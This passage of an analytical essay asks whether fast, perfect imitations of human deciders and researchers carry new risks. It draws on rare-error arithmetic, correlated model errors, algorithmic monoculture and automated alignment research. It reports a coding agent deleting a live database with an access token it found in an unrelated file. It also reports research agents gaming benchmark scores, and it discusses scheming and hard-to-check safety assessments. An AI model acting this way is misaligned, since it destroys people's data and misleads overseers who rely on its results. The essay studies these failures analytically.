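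Perrow also considers serious accidents inevitable, however rare, when a tightly coupled system is so complex that small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw. Knight is weak evidence for this claim, because the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the losses. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find Perrow too pessimistic, because engineers can loosen the coupling. For example, air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. Perrow himself mentions that air traffic control became less tightly coupled over time. Both sides also agree that people build tight coupling for efficiency.

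### Which errors can people undo?

An error that someone can easily reverse does less harm, however fast the system made it. The insurer can ask a claimant it has overpaid to return the money. It can also pay a claim it wrongly refused, but that won't undo the expensive loan the family took out in the meantime.

Even reversible errors take work to reverse. If reopening a file takes an hour, the officer's 5 errors take the company less than a day to reverse, while the imitation's 5,000 take 625 eight-hour days, or two and a half years of one person's work. Some errors that could be reversed on the first day will be permanent by the time somebody reaches the file.

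Most of what AI agents do may be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's public programming interface, and judged only 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, to be irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions. Anthropic's model Claude judged each action in isolation, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where work is unusually easy to undo.

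Whether an action is reversible also depends on the system that carries it out. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The single command it sent to Railway, the company that hosted the data, deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

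Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but by then there was nothing to cancel. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

A person could have ordered the same deletion through Railway's web dashboard and had 48 hours to reverse it, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Deletions ordered through the programming interface, which agents tend to use, took effect at once. Railway knew about the difference. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a member of staff explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

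With that 48-hour delay, Crane's warning would have arrived with more than 47 hours to spare. He could have cancelled the deletion on Friday afternoon, and the rental firms would have had their records on Saturday. Railway has since extended the delay to its programming interface, according to its notice *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

A careful engineer would probably have checked what the volume contained, so the agent was not a faithful copy of one. Still, an engineer who made the same mistake on the dashboard would have had two days to undo it. The number of decisions the agent made per day didn't matter here, because a single command did all the damage.

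A delay like Railway's helps only if somebody notices the error before the delay ends. People would notice a missing database within minutes, but a wrongly refused claim might not lead to a complaint for ten days, and a 48-hour delay would be long over by then.

### When results come back quickly

Fast feedback can make machine speed an advantage. Programmers often use automatic tests, which show within minutes whether a changed program still works. Suppose a programmer makes 10 changes a day and 1 is faulty. The tests find the fault in 5 minutes and she repairs it in 2 hours, so it lasts 125 minutes. A faithful imitation that works 100 times as fast makes 1,000 changes a day, of which 100 are faulty. The tests still take 5 minutes, but the imitation repairs each fault in a little over a minute, so a fault lasts about 6 minutes.

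| | Programmer | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Faults a day | 1 | 100 |
| Life of each fault | 125 minutes | about 6 minutes |
| Total life of a day's faults | 125 minutes | about 620 minutes |
| Total life of faults per 10 changes | 125 minutes | about 6 minutes |

For the same amount of work, the imitation's faults last a twentieth as long in total as the person's. Over a day, they last about five times as long in total, but the company gets a hundred times as many changes. If the changes go live before the tests finish, many customers would accept the longer total fault time in return for the extra changes.

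A little evidence suggests that coding agents use such feedback. In Anthropic's data, when its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped by itself, it did so 21% of the time to gather diagnostic information or test results. People also get frequent chances to step in, since the agent typically worked for only about 45 seconds before it stopped. But the longest stretches of work grew between October 2025 and January 2026. The length that only 1 stretch in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, about as long as Knight's router ran.

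Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. In Scharre's terms, these users had moved from approving each action to stopping the ones that went wrong. This protects them only when they can react before the damage is done.

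Automatic tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and their results have to reach the decider. Knight's router never received the information that orders had been completed. In the insurer's case, no computer has the information to begin with. The insurer could test the imitation on old files whose correct answers it already knows, and that would quickly expose some misread clauses. But if a refusal is wrong because something is missing from the file, the company learns of it only from the claimant's letter, which takes as long to arrive as it did when the officer decided 50 claims a day.

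## What changes when one judgment is applied thousands of times?

A rare mistake becomes likely when somebody repeats a task often enough. Suppose the claims officer has a one-in-a-million chance, on each claim, of sending the money to the wrong family. She decides about 500,000 claims in a 40-year career, so she will probably retire without making that mistake. Her perfect imitation has the same chance of making it on each claim, but decides its first million claims in 20 working days.

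### Rare errors and the number of decisions

If an error has probability $p$ on each decision, the decider avoids it on a single decision with probability $1-p$. When the decisions are independent, the decider avoids it on all $N$ of them with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of making the error at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

With $p$ at one in a million, this gives:

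| Decisions | Time for the officer | Time for the imitation | Chance of at least one error | Errors on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 40 years | 10 days | 39% | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 80 years | 20 days | 63% | 1 |
| 3 million | 240 years | 60 days | 95% | 3 |
| 500 million | 40,000 years | 40 years | almost 100% | 500 |

The officer's record is weak evidence about errors this rare. Even if her chance of making one were 6 in a million on each file, she would still have a 5% chance of finishing her career without any. Her employer therefore can't use a spotless record to rule out that rate, and an imitation with the same rate would make about three such errors every ten working days.

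### Finding rare errors before deployment

A copy is more useful than the officer for this purpose because the insurer can give it the same file 10,000 times, whereas she would remember the file and get annoyed. If the copy is faithful, its answers show how often she would make a mistake that she may never have made.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from small tests. They call the probability that a given query produces some unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A test that takes one answer per query can't measure this. If a query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, a single answer will almost always look as harmless as an answer to a query that never causes trouble. With $p_i$ as the elicitation probability of query $i$, the chance that at least one of $n$ queries produces the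 behaviour is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query.

Much of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a small test will probably miss the worst of them. Jones and colleagues infer how bad those are from the worst queries in the test. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. For each of the ten highest scores, they record the share of test queries that scored at least that high. When they plot the logarithm of that share against the score, the points tend to lie near a straight line, as extreme value theory predicts for many distributions. By extending the line, they can use a test of 1,000 queries to estimate the elicitation probability of the worst query in 100,000.

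The researchers tested this forecasting method on several Claude models, using queries that sought dangerous information. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The overall risk could be high even when no single query was likely to cause trouble, because many tiny probabilities added up.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can separate a serious problem from a remote one, but it leaves an insurer with a wide range. If the forecast is one error per million files and the true rate is within a factor of ten of that, the chance of at least one error in the first million claims could be anywhere from 10% to almost 100%. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and they assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries,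 which would no longer hold if a storm brought in a new kind of claim.

To use the method, a tester needs each query's elicitation probability, which takes a lot of computation to measure by repetition. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first tested the effect of repetition on five small open models, using 313 harmful requests. With a single answer per request, built from the model's most likely next words, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

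Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to estimate how often a model gives a rare harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves often, sample answers from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered version gives it half the time. Each appearance in the altered version's samples then counts as 1/5,000, and half of 1/5,000 is the original rate of 1 in 10,000. The method matched the results of repeatedly sampling the original model, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

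When another model reworded the requests without changing their meaning, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. So an insurer that had measured the error rate on one version of a claim might know little about the error rate on the next claimant's version, unless the officer's own judgment varied less with wording than these models' did.

### The same work done by a thousand officers

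A defender of the perfect-imitation argument can again reply that a thousand officers would also process a million claims in 20 days, with the same 63% chance of sending somebody's money to the wrong family. That chance depends only on the error rate and the number of decisions.

The reply is correct if somebody would have decided those claims anyway. It is weaker when making decisions becomes so easy that organizations make more of them, as when Australia's welfare department planned for almost 40 times as many Robodebt cases a year as its staff had investigated. If an insurer uses an imitation to re-examine every claim it has paid since 1990, any rare errors and any benefits would not otherwise have occurred.

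But the reply is only about the number of errors. A thousand officers and one imitation can average the same number of errors but expose the insurer to very different risks, because the officers' errors are spread out.

### Ten misreadings or a thousand

Suppose the insurer issues a new rule on storm damage. Each officer has a 1% chance of misreading it and sticks to her reading. If 1,000 officers read the rule independently, about 10 will get it wrong. Now suppose one imitation replaces them all, reads the rule once and applies that reading to every file. There is a 99% chance that all the work is right and a 1% chance that all of it is wrong.

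Let $X$ be the number of workloads decided under a wrong reading, where a workload is what one officer gets through in a day. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two readings, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. With $N$ workloads and a chance $p$ of misreading, the average of $X$ is $Np$ whatever the correlation. Its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is

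$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

When $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1, the variance grows by a factor of $N$, which here is 1,000.

The larger variance costs money and does harm when the insurer can correct only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose it has enough staff to redo 30 workloads before wrong refusals start to hurt families.

| | 1,000 independent officers | One imitation |
|---|---|---|
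| Workloads decided wrongly, on average | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 9.9 | 9,900 |
| Chance that every workload is right | about 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance that more than 30 are wrong | less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Wrong workloads left uncorrected, on average | almost 0 | 9.7 |

The staff can nearly always repair all of the officers' errors. With the imitation, they have nothing to repair 99 times in 100, but the other time they can repair only 30 workloads, leaving 970 uncorrected. The average number of errors is the same, but nearly all of the imitation's errors remain. The imitation also does more harm on average whenever each extra error does more harm than the one before, as when refused claimants all need the same few builders or lawyers.

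Some costs, though, are higher with the officers. If the insurer had to pay for a full investigation after any misreading, however small, it would pay almost every time with the officers and once in 100 times with the imitation.

The officers in the table are also unrealistically independent. Real officers attend the same training course, read the same manual and ask each other what a rule means. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between human forecasters' errors. If the officers' readings were correlated at 0.1, the imitation's variance would be about 10 times theirs, instead of the 1,000 times that results from assuming independence. At 0.3, it would be only about 3 times theirs. Under a common statistical model of correlated errors (the beta-binomial), officers with a correlation of 0.1 would leave about 5 workloads uncorrected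 on average, compared with the imitation's 9.7, so the imitation is still worse in this example, but by a factor of about two.

### When do copies repeat a mistake?

The example assumes that the imitation reads the rule once. The engineers could instead make it reread the rule for every claim, with an independent chance of misreading it each time. It would then misread the rule in about 500 of a day's 50,000 claims, scattered at random. Ten confused officers would get the same number wrong, but the chance of the imitation getting every claim wrong in a day would almost disappear.

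Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found a similar difference in language models. When Ali drew each answer from a model independently, groups of questions showed no detectable tendency to be right or wrong together. The tendency appeared when all the questions in one run shared a random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. An office creates that kind of shared cause when it has one copy summarise the new rule and then pastes the summary into every other copy's instructions.

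Drawing new answers doesn't help with a mistake that is part of the policy itself. An error rate of 1% can mean a 1% chance of error on every file, or certain error on one kind of file that makes up 1% of the total. If the officer always misjudges damage to flat roofs, every copy of her misjudges it every time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates these two kinds of error in models that make rough numerical estimates. A model's repeated answers to a question scattered independently around its usual answer, so averaging them would remove the scatter. But the usual answer was itself off, and every draw included that error.

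### Do different models make different mistakes?

The insurer might try to restore variety by building its imitations on models from several companies. This works only if the models fail on different files, and current models often fail on the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if wrong answers were random. Across 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes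 grow more similar as the models become more capable. So there is little reason to expect better models to make more varied mistakes.

The comparison with random guessing exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are tempting and people would choose them too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair of models with the agreement expected from how often models in general choose a question's wrong options. This better tests whether two particular models are unusually alike. The distinction matters less to a claimant, who loses the money whether the models made the same mistake because they share training data or because the wrong answer was tempting.

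A vote among models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

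The variance formula also shows how many independent opinions a group of correlated ones is worth. For $N$ opinions with correlation $\rho$, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

In the study of numerical estimates, different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty answers are therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than about 1.7. The same arithmetic applies to agreement among imitated researchers, so that agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks.

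Spiro reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions. But some of that correlation arises because the world is unpredictable. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who sensibly gave every question a 30% chance would have errors correlated at exactly 1, because the same events would surprise both. Spiro also found that people's errors before ChatGPT's release followed a pattern close to the models' across five subject areas, which suggests that the models inherited some of their biases from human writing.

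None of this evidence comes from models built to imitate particular people. A perfect imitation would have the same blind spots as the person it copied and no others, so an insurer could keep the variety of judgment in its office by copying all 1,000 officers instead of one. It would then have to copy its mediocre officers along with its best. The copies would probably also be more alike than the officers themselves, since current imitations miss most of what sets individuals apart.

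### Asking somebody else

If one officer refuses a claim, the claimant can ask for another officer. If each officer independently has a 1% chance of misreading the storm rule, the chance that both misread it is 1 in 10,000. If both requests go to copies with the same reading, the chance is 1 in 100, and the second request achieves nothing. Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*, after the planting of a single crop.

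The largest body of evidence comes from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that all used screening models from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each job either recommended them or didn't. Employers seldom looked further at applicants the model hadn't recommended, so the researchers counted them as rejected.

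Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected every time. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the decisions were independent, only about 3% of these applicants would have been rejected all four times. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, again more than chance would predict.

We would expect some of this excess from any competent screening, because a weak applicant does badly everywhere. To check, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms that did not all use the same screening company. In that experiment, the rate of rejection by every firm was what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so few candidates were weak enough for every firm to reject.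 The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor and how much from real differences between applicants.

When the company ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. In a simulation where people applied somewhat more widely than they had in reality, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 1 in 1,000. If the decisions had been independent, they would have needed 10.

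### A better algorithm and worse results

A shared algorithm can also lower the overall quality of decisions, even if it is more accurate than each of the judgments it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in a random order, and each can use either its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one that its rival can also use.

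In an invented case, two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Each firm can use its own ranking, which is correct half the time, or a shared ranking, which is correct 53% of the time. When a ranking isn't correct, it is in random order. If both firms use their own rankings, their two hires are worth 4.54 in total on average. If both use the shared one, the total is 4.53. Yet each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, so both will choose it.

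The loss comes from the firm that chooses second. With its own ranking, it may spot a good candidate whom the first firm's ranking put at the bottom. With the shared ranking, it takes the next name on a list that may already have misled its rival. Kleinberg and Raghavan's Theorem 1 shows that, under two general conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always some more accurate shared ranking that produces this result. The conditions are that the second firm gains from a fresh ranking of equal quality, and that it gains when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

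In the invented case the loss is only about a quarter of 1%, and later work suggests that such losses are usually limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Firms that can choose their own methods will look for independent information when it benefits them, but a claimant can't do that because the insurer chooses who decides the claim.

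### Can a harmless quirk become a wrong?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that a rule can wrong a person when everybody applies it, even though a single official applying it would wrong nobody. If so, people could have a complaint even when average quality has not dropped.

The argument begins with a single employer who picks people by some pointless test, such as whether they enjoy puns. The test is arbitrary in the sense that it doesn't serve the employer's own aims, but employers owe applicants no general duty to pursue those aims efficiently. An applicant who fails the test has had bad luck but has not been wronged, unless the employer promised to use other criteria or the test is a cover for something like racial discrimination. She can apply to the next employer, who may use a different test.

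If every employer uses the same test, an applicant who fails it will be rejected everywhere. Exclusion from a whole area of life, such as work or credit, seriously damages a person's prospects, and Creel and Hellman hold that anyone who causes such damage must justify it. An arbitrary rule provides no justification, while one that serves the employers' aims provides some, but perhaps not enough. Creel and Hellman conclude that the remedy should be to make decisions less uniform. For example, a company could keep several equally accurate models that make different mistakes and choose one at random for each applicant.

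Hedden and Raghavan (2026) disagree in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, though Manish Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof. They argue that if the number of jobs and applicants is fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A candidate ranked second on a shared list can still be hired, because she is at the top once the first firm has hired the person above her. If many firms use different algorithms, a person can still happen to be rejected by all of them.

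This is a strong reply for jobs, but it depends on a limit that insurance claims don't have. When one firm hires the top candidate, everyone else moves up a place, but no other claimant moves up when an insurer wrongly refuses a valid claim, and the same mistake can lead to every valid claim being refused. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that monoculture may exclude more people where nothing limits how many deciders can favour the same person. Their example is film awards, which every jury could give to the same actor.

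Creel and Hellman's argument doesn't fit the claims officer perfectly either. A policyholder has a contract, so an arbitrary refusal wrongs her even if no other officer would have made it. The argument fits better at an earlier stage, when insurers decide whom to cover. If one underwriter arbitrarily rejects houses with thatched roofs, the owners can try another insurer. But if every insurer runs a copy of that underwriter, they can't insure their homes, and in many places they can't get a mortgage either.

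Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection more compelling, that a single shared decider may stop learning. Suppose people must keep choosing between two options and always take the one that has done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone who shares the same information abandons it, and nobody finds out that it was better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, groups with separate records identify the better option more often, because some group will probably keep trying it. If a few officers at an insurer accept a kind of evidence that the others reject, the insurer will eventually learn whether those claims were honest, but if every copy rejects it, the insurer has no such cases to learn from.

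### What uniformity is good for

Uniform treatment has advantages. Among 1,000 officers, the ten who misread the storm rule refuse people whose neighbours get paid for the same damage, so a family's result depends on which officer handles its file. Using one imitation for every file removes that dependence. Even a perfect imitation leaves some chance, because the officer herself would pay a certain file on 95 mornings out of 100 and ask for documents on the other 5. Her copy would give two such identical files different answers almost 10% of the time. The engineers could make it always give the most likely answer, but it would then be more consistent than she is, and no longer a perfect imitation.

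Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove, since the results follow directly from one ranking. With many deciders, an unfair pattern can come from the way their separate judgments combine, even if no single decider causes it. People's errors are correlated too, as when hiring managers overrate attractive candidates, and an employer can't retrain every manager in the country.

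A company can also test an algorithm in ways that it can't test its staff. Bommasani and colleagues could find out how 939 people would have fared with jobs they never applied for, because the models could score them all again. An insurer that discovers its imitation has misread a rule can explain the rule properly, rerun the imitation on every old file, and list the families whose answer changes. With human officers, it would have to work out which ten had misread the rule and then reopen their files by hand.

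After that, a single repair corrects every copy, whereas a thousand officers would need a memo, which some of them would misread. But the company has to be willing to make the repair. The department behind Robodebt had only one rule to change, and kept it. A bad repair also reaches every copy. Knight's attempted fix gave all eight servers a fault that only one of them had before.

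## Does the objection apply to imitated researchers who only give advice?

A deleted database or a wrongly refused claim does harm as soon as a computer carries out the decision. A researcher produces documents, which have no effect until somebody reads them and acts on them. Johnswentworth's 2021 comment was about imitated alignment researchers, and people who propose imitating somebody they trust still most often want to speed up AI safety research. The objection may therefore be weakest in the case that matters most to defenders of the perfect-imitation argument.

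### The case for automating safety research

AI systems are beginning to speed up the development of more capable AI systems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith expects time to run out if the work of making them safe still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, unless little work turns out to be needed or developers hold back.

Carlsmith therefore wants to build AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) and argues that it is no harder to build than a safe superintelligence. So if people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build these automated researchers first, then build the superintelligence with their help. This would work at least as well as using human labour alone, and would be much faster.

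The definition concerns the quality of the work, so the system needn't copy anybody. But if the perfect-imitation argument is right, a perfect imitation of a top researcher should qualify, because it would do the work "at least as well as people".

A defender can add that research is only advice. Suppose a laboratory's human researchers write 100 papers a year, and its staff can carefully read 100. The laboratory then replaces the researchers with perfect imitations that write 10,000. If it acts only on papers that somebody has read, and readers choose them at random, the error rate among those papers is the same as before. The other 9,900 can be left unread indefinitely, whereas a family with a flooded house can't wait that long for a decision.

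This reply protects the laboratory but gives up the speed, since the staff still learn from only 100 papers a year. To gain anything, they have to choose well which papers to read. Suppose 1 paper in 100 reports a striking result that is true, and another 1 in 100 reports a striking result because of a flaw that readers can't see. Staff who read 100 papers at random will find about one of each. If they read only striking papers, they will find about 50 of each. The extra true results may make this worthwhile, but choosing this way raises the share of convincing mistakes in what they read from 1% to 50%, even if the copying is perfect.

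### Five reasons why errors may be harder to find

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes how research of this kind could lead to the release of a new system. An AI agent and a team of people study how to make the next, more capable agent safe. Their work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden aim. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the next agent, which helps assess its own successor.

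Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents that aren't scheming could produce a convincing but wrong assessment, because the work involves judgments that people are bad at checking. One example is judging how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a much more capable one. Human researchers get such judgments wrong too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an automated researcher's mistakes would be harder to find. Some of these reasons don't apply if the imitation is perfect.

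One is *optimisation pressure*, which arises because developers train agents partly on human approval. Suppose a study contains ten errors and reviewers would catch nine. Training that penalises whatever reviewers object to will remove those nine and leave the one they miss. That alone does no extra harm, because review would have caught the nine anyway. The harm grows if the remaining error makes results look better, because training then rewards it and the agent makes it more often. An imitation is trained to match a person, whether or not reviewers like the result, so a perfect copy makes errors that reviewers miss no more often than the original does. However, a laboratory that picks the most striking of many papers brings back some of this pressure.

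A perfect copy would also avoid what Bowkis and colleagues call *alien mistakes*. In their example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested detects the test from the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. A perfect copy would make only mistakes that the researcher might make, and colleagues have practice finding those. Since current imitations are far from perfect, both reasons still apply to real systems.

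Perfect copying can worsen the problem of correlated research. Agents built on the same model already share training data and methods. Copies of one researcher would also share her education, favourite techniques and blind spots.

The volume of research doesn't depend on how good the copying is. More papers contain more errors in total, and hurried reviewers catch fewer of them. Bowkis and colleagues add that an assessment based on more evidence can have more hidden connections between its parts.

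Their remaining reason is that the solution for a superintelligent system may rest on arguments that people can't follow. Whether this applies to an imitation depends on how long it runs. If a copy of a human researcher works for as long as she would, her colleagues should be able to follow its papers. If it works for a thousand subjective years, it may build on concepts that nobody else has learned. A person might still follow each step but wouldn't live long enough to check them all.

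### Ten papers that share one assumption

To show how correlation can mislead an assessor, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each offering evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten assume the *persona selection model*, a theory that explains an AI agent's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. Each paper may be sound, given that theory, but the assessor would be wrong to count them as ten independent pieces of evidence.

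Some invented figures show how large the mistake can be. Suppose that before any research the chance of scheming is 50%. Each paper reports a test that always gives a reassuring result if the agent is safe, and does so half the time if it is scheming. If the tests are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to 1 in 1,025.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten tests are reassuring whatever the agent is like. The chance of scheming, given ten reassuring results, is then

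$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.2}{(0.8 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.2) + 1} \approx 0.17$$

or about 1 in 6. Another 90 papers of the same kind would hardly change this figure, because nearly all the remaining doubt concerns the theory they share.

Human researchers can share a wrong theory too. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. But ten human research groups will often include somebody who distrusts the prevailing theory, while ten copies of one researcher will include a sceptic only if she is one.

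The developer might try to avoid the problem by having an agent choose a few key papers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the result would then depend on how well the agent judges which papers matter.

### Acting before the evidence comes back

Much of science corrects its mistakes when later work exposes them, as when physicists abandoned the aether after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Safety research on a powerful new agent may not get that chance, because the decisive evidence is how the agent behaves when it could do serious harm. If the research is wrong, the developer may find out only after releasing the agent.

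Human assessors would face the same difficulty. Faster research makes it worse by giving people less time to learn from each release before the next. Suppose people take three months to find a fault in a deployed agent. If each new agent takes a year to build and assess, they find the fault nine months before the next release. If imitations cut that year to a week, 13 more agents will have been released by the time anyone finds the fault, each assessed with help from the one before it. This can happen even if the imitations are as good at research as the people they imitate.

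### Who has to do the checking?

Suppose a laboratory lets AI agents invent its safety methods and judges each method by how the resulting models perform in tests. *Automation collapse* (Irving, Korbak and Hilton, 2024) argues that people would still have to do the work of safety assurance. They would need a good reason to think the tests would catch an unsafe model, without knowing what method the agents will invent. Finding that reason takes much the same work as justifying a method people wrote themselves. The automated plan therefore "collapses" into a human-designed plan that deserves the same scrutiny, though it may make progress much faster.

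The laboratory could instead have people read the agents' reasoning, including their new methods, experiments and arguments for trusting the results. This avoids the collapse but gives the readers more work. Irving and colleagues advise deciding in advance who will read the reasoning and what will count as good evidence.

They leave aside plans in which people simply trust the agents to know when they are right. If a laboratory would want colleagues to check a trusted researcher's judgment before it released a dangerous system on her word, it has the same reason to check even a perfect imitation of her.

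A fast researcher can also produce evidence that needs checks slower work seldom needs. Irving and colleagues give the example of repeatedly rewording a harmless request until a mostly well-behaved model misbehaves. The request would look natural and the answer damning, but the combination might almost never occur in practice. Someone working by hand might try 20 wordings, while an automated researcher might try 20,000. Readers can't tell how strong the evidence is unless they know how many wordings were tried.

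### Research that a computer can score

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments on automated safety research, both on problems where a computer could score the results. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the April experiment, which was on *weak-to-strong supervision*, where a weak AI model trains a stronger one by showing it answers the weak model considers good. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to train systems more capable than themselves. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, while a separate server scored each idea. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 if it performed as well as it possibly could.

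The August experiment appears in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), in small open models. For each idea, a copy trained a model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks. The evaluators hid another benchmark from the copies to see whether the improvement carried over.

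| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9 | 5 for each fault |
| Time | 5 days, 800 agent-hours in all | up to 48 hours for each fault |
| Cost per agent-hour | $22, including model training | about $4, for running the agent only |
| Human comparison | 2 researchers working for 7 days | 30 ideas from 28 researchers, with up to 8 hours for each researcher |
| Human result | 0.23 of the gap closed | worse than the best agent method on all 7 faults compared |
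| Agents' result | 0.97 of the gap closed | 26% to 96% of the gap closed, depending on the fault |

In August the agents passed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. The April results didn't always carry over. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks that the agents had not seen, but 0.47 on coding tasks, and it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full training system. The August methods carried over better, and also worked on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

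Chen and colleagues warn against treating their human baseline as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted ideas and could not revise them after seeing the results, while the agents got a score after every attempt. This reverses the insurance example, where only the person received feedback. Part of the agents' advantage may therefore come from their role instead of their ability. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which somewhat inflates it.

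Copies of one model also tended to produce similar ideas. When Anthropic gave all its agents the same starting point in April, their ideas quickly converged and they made much less progress. In August, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach. This did not obviously hurt the results, since runs with more varied ideas scored no better than others.

Some agents tried to game the scoring. In April, one found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model give that answer. In August, monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues didn't report any of the 39 as a winning method.

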